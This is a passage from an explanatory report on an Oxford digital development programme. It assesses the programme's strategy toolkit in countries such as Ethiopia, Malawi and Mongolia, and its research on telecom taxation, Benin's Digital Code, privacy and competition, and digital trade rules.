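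The Kit's influence on government documents is unusually easy to trace in Malawi. The government's ten-year implementation plan, published in 2021, repeats two of the digital strategy's actions in full, one on training teachers to use technology and another on using local volunteers to spread digital skills. The plan weakened other parts of the strategy. For example, the strategy called for phasing out a 10% tax on data and text messages, but the plan committed only to "review" taxes on the sector. Even the exact matches show only that officials copied or shared the text, not that anyone carried out the actions.

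In most of the other countries, reform was already under way. Ethiopia had been opening its telecoms market since 2018, although Said thought the strategy sped this up by explaining the government's plans to new investors. Bangladesh had published a digital vision in 2009, and Mongolia had begun connecting its ministries' data in 2016. The Kit brought almost entirely new thinking only to the governments of Malawi and Lesotho, where the results were still mostly documents and funding decisions.

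Participants did value the process itself. One businessperson in Malawi said it had encouraged their company to go ahead sooner with existing plans, because others seemed likely to join in. Ndulu and colleagues conclude that the Kit was worthwhile given its low cost, but they accept that a pessimist could reasonably say change was coming anyway.

### After the programme closed

The book's evidence ends in 2022, and several of the governments it describes have since lost power. Lesotho elected a new government in October 2022. Public Digital's *PD Session*, an account of a 2023 event at which Stuart and Chowdhury spoke, described the Kit's impact in Bangladesh as fundamental and said that coalitions formed through the work still existed. But Sheikh Hasina's government, which had made "Digital Bangladesh" its slogan, fell in August 2024. South Africa's ruling party lost its majority that year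 and had to form a coalition, and Malawi's voters returned Peter Mutharika to the presidency in 2025. The early results are therefore weak evidence of whether the strategies could survive after the governments that sponsored them lost power.

Abiy has stayed in office, so Ethiopia's strategy ran its full term without a change of leader. The Council of Ministers approved a successor strategy in November 2025, according to Shega's *Ethiopia's Ministerial Council Approves Digital 2030 Strategy* (2025). At the launch a month later, Abiy said the old strategy had met its goals "to an almost full extent", according to *PM Abiy Ahmed Launches Digital Strategy that Aims to Foster Inclusive Prosperity* (2025) by ENA, the state news agency.

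The new strategy, the Government of Ethiopia's *Digital Ethiopia 2030*, is more critical of the old one. It lists gains: more than 800 digital public services, 25 million people with a digital ID, and internet use at 45% of the population. But it also reports fragmented efforts, weak skills in the civil service, access that favoured towns, and little uptake in manufacturing, one of the four priority sectors. Unclear performance indicators had made progress hard to track, so it is difficult to see how Abiy could know that nearly all the goals had been met.

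Digital payments offer the strongest evidence of the strategy's influence. The National Bank of Ethiopia's *Ethiopia Launches Phase Two of National Digital Payments Strategy* (2025) reported that mobile money accounts had grown from under one million in 2020 to 128.5 million at the end of 2024. The bank credited most of this growth to non-bank providers, which its draft law would have shut out. The number of accounts overstates how many people benefit, since Ethiopia has only about 130 million inhabitants, many of them children. The share of adults using formal financial services rose more slowly, from 35% in 2017 to just over 46% in 2023.

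Other organisations may also deserve credit for Ethiopia's progress. The World Bank's *Empowering Ethiopians by Laying the Digital Foundations for Economic Growth* (2025) says that three projects the Bank has supported since 2021 have benefited more than seven million people. It also says that 33% of Ethiopians had a mobile subscription in 2024, up from 26% in 2020. The government's figure is 71%, probably because it counts subscriptions and many people have more than one.

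In Mongolia, the e-Mongolia platform has remained in use since its patron, Oyun-Erdene, lost office in June 2025. Two more prime ministers have followed. The first claimed to have laid the foundation for a digital future in his first 100 days, according to the Cabinet Secretariat of Mongolia's *G.Zandanshatar*, although e-Mongolia was nearly five years old by then. In April 2025 the platform offered 1,264 services from 88 public bodies and had two million users, about 88% of the adult population, according to E-Mongolia Academy, the state agency behind it. The Open Government Partnership's *Digitalization, Availability, and Accessibility of Government Services*, an outside assessment, found that the government had completed its commitment to expand and improve the platform, with moderate early results.

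The primer's target was to have every service online by 2025. In June 2026, at the launch of a new platform for businesses, Shuud.mn's *"E-Business 2.0" платформ хэрэглээнд нэвтэрлээ* (2026) reported that the government had raised the share of services online from 79% to 100%. The 79% referred to 18,520 types of service from thousands of public organisations. Mongolia has also risen in the UN's ranking of online government, from 92nd in 2020, according to E-Mongolia Academy, to 42nd this year, according to *Монгол Улс цахим засаглалийн индексээр дэлхийд 42, Азид 15 дугаар байрт орлоо* (2026) by the public broadcaster, МҮОНРТ.

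The Kit was a small part of the investment behind this rise. The Cabinet Secretariat of Mongolia (2026) reported that over a decade the country had put 104 billion tugriks (about $30 million) of public money and $226.7 million in foreign loans and aid into digital systems. The Kit's designers had wanted countries to look beyond online government to broader reforms. Mongolia had hoped the process would help it depend less on mining, but neither the number of online services nor the UN ranking measures that dependence.

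## What did its research say about trade, competition, data and AI?

The programme published some of its research in its own Digital Pathways Paper Series. Paper 9 drew lessons from the Kit, Paper 11 was about taxes on phones and data in sub-Saharan Africa, and Paper 12 assessed Benin's digital law. Papers 14 and 15, by the law professors Firoz Cachalia and Jonathan Klaaren, covered privacy and digital health in South Africa. Wits University lists these two papers as the product of the Mandela Institute's work for the programme. Omidyar Network funded the Benin paper and co-funded the tax paper with Britain's Global Challenges Research Fund. Other research, including the work on competition and on British trade policy, came out elsewhere.

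### Taxes on phones and data

By 2019, 3G networks covered about three-quarters of the people in sub-Saharan Africa, but only about a third used the internet. Ndulu, Joseph and Tryphone (2021), in *Fiscal Regimes and Digital Transformation in Sub-Saharan Africa*, asked how much taxes contributed to this gap. Many governments in the region treated phone companies as "cash cows", because digital records made the sector's rapid growth easy to see. On average, taxes made up about 17% of a handset's price, and in Zambia they made up 33%. Many countries also charged import duty on network equipment while letting in other capital goods duty-free.

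The authors first looked for factors associated with internet use. Using data on 40 countries from 2014 to 2019, they compared each country with itself over time, which removes permanent differences between countries. A 1% rise in phone ownership was associated with a rise of about 2.1% in internet use, compared with about 1% for the same rise in income and about 0.5% for network coverage. The authors then tried to show that taxes hold back phone ownership, affordability and coverage.

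This second step is much weaker. Across countries, the correlation between handset taxes and phone ownership was only −0.17. A 10% lower data price went with 3.1% more internet use, and the paper assumes that a 10% cut in taxes would do the same. But taxes on phone use averaged 21%, so cutting them by a tenth would lower the price by less than 2% and raise internet use by roughly half a percent. For network coverage, the paper's coefficients imply that a 10% tax cut would raise internet use by 0.85%, but the paper gives 8.5%. Ndulu's colleagues published a near-final version after he died, which may explain the error.

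Uganda provides better evidence that a badly designed tax can drive people offline. In 2018 it introduced a daily charge for using social media. According to Ndulu and colleagues, the number of internet users fell by 30%. Some people went back to text messages, and others avoided the charge by using office Wi-Fi or software that hid what they were doing. The government later replaced the charge with a tax on internet bundles.

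The tax paper recommended phasing out taxes that apply only to the digital sector. It also proposed "freemium taxation", which would tax data packages only above a basic size. Poor people mostly buy small prepaid bundles, which tend to be worse value, so they would get most of the benefit. They would start to pay tax as they bought more data. The authors did not want to exempt the whole sector. They thought governments would accept the cuts more readily if those governments also taxed multinationals that sell digital services in a country without having a taxable presence there.

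The paper argues that tax cuts would eventually pay for themselves, though a finance minister would also want to know what happens to revenue in the meantime. Much of its evidence comes from studies for GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, whose members would benefit from the cuts. In one simulation, Ghana's tax revenue would have been 38% higher by 2017 if the country had abolished all its mobile taxes except VAT in 2007. Ghana didn't do this, so the estimate is untested.

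The East Africa Tax and Governance Network's *Challenges in Domestic Revenue Mobilization from the Digital Economy and the Telecommunication Sector* (2025) instead lists tax incentives for telecoms companies, and the prices they set on deals between their own subsidiaries, among the obstacles to raising revenue. Both accounts could be right, since customers may pay too much tax on airtime while companies pay too little on profits.

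Two of the same researchers returned to the subject with a colleague in *Determinants of Digital Transformation in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Tryphone, Joseph and Ndanshau, 2023). The paper used data up to 2021 and again found that coverage, phone ownership and income mattered, as did literacy. This finding supports the first step of the original argument but not the claim that tax cuts pay for themselves.

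### Benin's Digital Code

Benin passed one of Africa's first comprehensive digital laws in 2017. Its 647 articles cover telecoms, online commerce, electronic signatures, personal data and cybercrime. Qhotsokoane, Kira and Stewart (2021) praised much of it in *Fostering inclusive economic growth*. The telecoms regulator limited prices to operators' costs plus a reasonable profit, and data became cheaper than in Togo or Burkina Faso. Internet access still cost 22% of monthly income. Benin also rose from 138th to 80th in a global cybersecurity index in one year. Countries score points on that index for passing laws and creating agencies, so the rise is not evidence of fewer attacks.

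The data protection rules resemble the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). People can object to the use of their data, correct it or have it deleted. Companies may send it only to countries with adequate protection, although the Council of Ministers can authorise transfers to other countries. The president's office can also order an internet shutdown without court or parliamentary approval. Qhotsokoane and colleagues thought so much discretion would worry investors as well as citizens.

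The larger problem was that most people had not heard of the law. In a survey by the African School of Economics, 35.6% of individuals had heard of the Code, and about a quarter of those, or roughly 9% of everyone surveyed, knew what was in it. Among firms that did business online, 39% had never heard of it. Qhotsokoane and colleagues inferred that enforcement was weak, since companies would have noticed if the rules were being applied to them. They recommended publicising and enforcing the existing law, and filling its gaps on competition, digital taxation and data ownership.

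They also hoped that Benin would set an example for West Africa. But Marc-André Loko, a Beninese digital official, said in the Global Economic Governance Programme's interview with him, *Marc-André Loko*, that Benin's neighbours lacked the same frameworks and that fitting into the region remained a major challenge. The American law firm Jones Day had helped to draw up the Code, and many poor countries would struggle to afford such help without outside money.

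### When privacy and competition conflict

Benin's Code contained little about companies like Google and Facebook, which charge users nothing and earn money from their data. Competition authorities usually look for harm in higher prices, so they can miss it where the price is zero. Kira, Sinha and Srinivasan (2021), in *Regulating digital ecosystems*, proposed treating the data people give up as part of the price, and privacy as part of the quality of a service. Kira's co-authors were at the IDFC Institute, a think tank in Mumbai. The article doesn't name the programme, but its acknowledgements include several programme staff, and it had the same funders as the tax paper.

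The authors set out four ways in which privacy and competition can interact.

| | Competition gains | Competition suffers |
|---|---|---|
| **Privacy gains** | A search engine such as DuckDuckGo wins users by not tracking them | Apple restricts tracking by other firms' apps but exempts its own |
| **Privacy suffers** | A dominant firm has to share its users' data with rivals | A firm with few rivals collects more data than users would otherwise accept |

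A regulator who looks only at privacy can miss effects on competition. Apple, for example, changed its iPhone software so that other companies' apps had to ask users for permission to track them. This protected users, but it also made advertising less profitable for those apps and pushed them towards charging fees, of which Apple takes 15–30%. Google's plan to block other firms' tracking in Chrome, which had over 65% of the browser market, raised a similar concern.

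Kira and colleagues wanted competition authorities to use data protection law as their benchmark for when a dominant company takes too much data. Germany's authority had already done this in 2019, when it ruled that Facebook had abused its dominance by combining users' data from other services without valid consent, which broke the GDPR. The EU's Court of Justice accepted the principle in the same case in 2023. Kira and colleagues also wanted authorities to consider data when reviewing mergers, perhaps by making the merged firms keep their databases separate. When they wrote, no authority had blocked a merger because of privacy.

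Critics of this approach say that users have read the terms and made their choice, and that the value of privacy is too subjective for competition law. Kira and colleagues reply that privacy notices are often vague or misleading, and that ordinary competition cases also involve subjective judgements. The first reply is convincing, but the second is less so because prices at least give an authority a common unit. Data protection law can be used to decide whether a practice is legal, but not to measure how much it harms consumers.

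The framework is also difficult for poorer countries to apply because it assumes, as the authors acknowledge, that a country has both data protection rules and a robust competition policy. Benin had a new data protection authority but no independent body to review mergers. India was closer to having both. After it passed a data protection law, Srinivasan, Sinha and Modi (2023) argued in *Drafting a pro-antitrust and data protection regulatory framework* that India's data protection and competition rules could now work together. The debate continues, and Birch and Adediji (2025), in *Undermining competition, undermining markets*, describe many governments reforming their competition policies out of concern about large technology firms.

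### Inclusion, cybersecurity and education

The tax paper measured digital transformation by the share of people who use the internet. By that measure, a person who can afford only a few megabytes a month counts as an internet user, but is hardly included in a digital economy. Matthew Sharp, a postdoctoral fellow at the School, took a broader view in a working paper for the programme, which he later turned into an article for the *World Bank Research Observer*. He divided digital inclusion into use, quality of access, affordability and skills, according to the Blavatnik School of Government. He examined how household surveys, firm surveys and international organisations measure each one, and pointed out weaknesses that researchers often overlook.

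Noran Fouad, a research associate on the programme, studied cybersecurity at universities, which faced many more attacks after the pandemic moved teaching online. Governments tended to leave these attacks to each university's IT department. Fouad argued in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* that this was a mistake and that universities needed a national strategy, according to the Blavatnik School of Government. She thought policymakers paid too much attention to spectacular attacks and too little to everyday ones. EdTech Hub interviewed her about using evidence on cybersecurity to improve technology programmes in education.

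The programme also helped set up an executive course on digital change in education systems. The Blavatnik School of Government scheduled four days online in April 2021 and a week in Oxford that summer, and offered to pay for everything, including flights. It wanted ministers, senior officials and presidential advisers from low- and middle-income countries, and invited applications from finance, planning and revenue departments as well as education. Stefan Dercon directed the course with Chris Stone, a professor at the School, and Ndulu had been due to give the opening session.

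### Digital trade

The research with the clearest effect on a policy debate was about Britain. After leaving the European Union, Britain had to negotiate its own trade agreements, which increasingly included digital rules. Rules on cross-border data flows commit a government to let companies move data abroad, with exceptions for aims such as privacy. Bans on data localisation stop a government from requiring companies to keep their data or servers in the country. Source-code rules stop a government from demanding to see a company's software code as a condition of selling there. Britain accepted all three in its 2020 agreement with Japan, where the source-code rule also covers algorithms.

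Such rules help companies operating across borders, but they can limit what a government may regulate later. They also forced Britain to choose between partners. The United States had pushed for free movement of data, while the EU restricts transfers of personal data to countries whose protection it considers inadequate. According to the Blavatnik School, Kira told the *New Statesman* that Britain had "a lot" to lose if it was not aligned with the EU. If the EU stopped recognising British data protection as adequate, firms would need extra legal safeguards to receive data from European customers.

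The British government had called digital trade a priority but had not explained its approach, so the programme held a workshop with the School's Global Economic Governance Programme, the British branch of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC UK), and Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights. According to the Blavatnik School of Government, businesses, unions, charities, academics and government officials discussed problems that the trade researcher Emily Jones and her team had identified. Including both a business lobby and a privacy campaign as hosts gave officials a chance to hear objections from each before signing more agreements.

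The team then published a longer study, *The UK and digital trade*, on 15 February 2021. On 31 March, Jones, Kira and Danilo Garrido Alves published nine recommendations to the government on the Blavatnik School of Government's blog. During these months they called for a strategy setting out Britain's approach across all its negotiations. Without one, Britain could settle questions about privacy or regulation separately in each set of talks, and might find it hard to refuse one partner a concession it had already made to another.

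The House of Commons International Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, later recommended that the government publish such a strategy. The Blavatnik School, the researchers' own institution, says the committee's report on digital trade and data quoted the School's research extensively. This is good evidence that the research reached Parliament, but it doesn't show that it changed government policy, since a select committee can only make recommendations and other witnesses may have asked for the same thing.

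This was an unusual success for a programme about developing countries. Britain has a large services industry and could expect to influence the agreements it signed, whereas poorer countries often have to respond to rules others have written. Qhotsokoane and colleagues found that Benin had adopted many of its rules on digital markets in response to pressure from Europe, Asia and North America. Signing an agreement with a strong commitment to free data flows might conflict with Benin's restrictions on sending personal data abroad. A country in that position has even more need than Britain to decide what it wants before talks begin.

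Trade rules may also affect the tax paper's plan to raise more from multinationals. In Bot Populi's *Trade Rules vs Tax Rights*, Karishma Banga of King's College London said researchers had paid too little attention to how digital trade rules limit a country's ability to tax its digital economy. Many agreements, for example, ban customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software downloads and streamed films. A government that had signed such an agreement could not use these duties to help replace airtime taxes.

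### AI and digital public infrastructure

The programme published very little on AI. The Blavatnik School does not list AI among the programme's research subjects, and none of the papers described above is mainly about it. The trade research came closest, because a rule that protects source code and algorithms also applies to much of the software in an AI system.

After the programme had closed, Jones (2023) examined in *Digital disruption* how trade officials were responding to AI while governments and technology firms competed to set international rules for it. A later policy brief by Jones and seven co-authors argued that source-code secrecy provisions in trade agreements hinder the regulation of AI. For instance, a regulator may want to inspect the code of a job-screening system before it goes on sale, but agreements often allow access only for a specific investigation. According to the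 Blavatnik School of Government, the brief recommended revising or removing these provisions so that regulators could do their work while companies kept legitimate business secrets.

The programme worked on several parts of digital public infrastructure, but the School's description of it doesn't use the term. The term became common in development policy mostly after the programme closed, especially during India's G20 presidency in 2023. The Kit included identity, payment and data-exchange systems, and Kira and colleagues studied data sharing, including rules that let users move their data between platforms. They warned that such rules could backfire because small firms might struggle with the cost of compliance, and dominant firms could gain even more data if everyone adopted their technical standards.

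Governments have since made shared systems a target. At a summit in Benin in November 2025, ministers from West and Central Africa adopted the Cotonou Declaration, described in the African Eye Report's *Harnessing Digital Potential to Unlock Inclusive Growth and Job Creation*. By 2030 they want digital identity and payment systems that work together, affordable broadband for 90% of people, and common frameworks for cybersecurity, data governance and AI. Common frameworks would address Loko's complaint about mismatched laws, but the experience with Benin's Code suggests they will be easier to adopt than to enforce.
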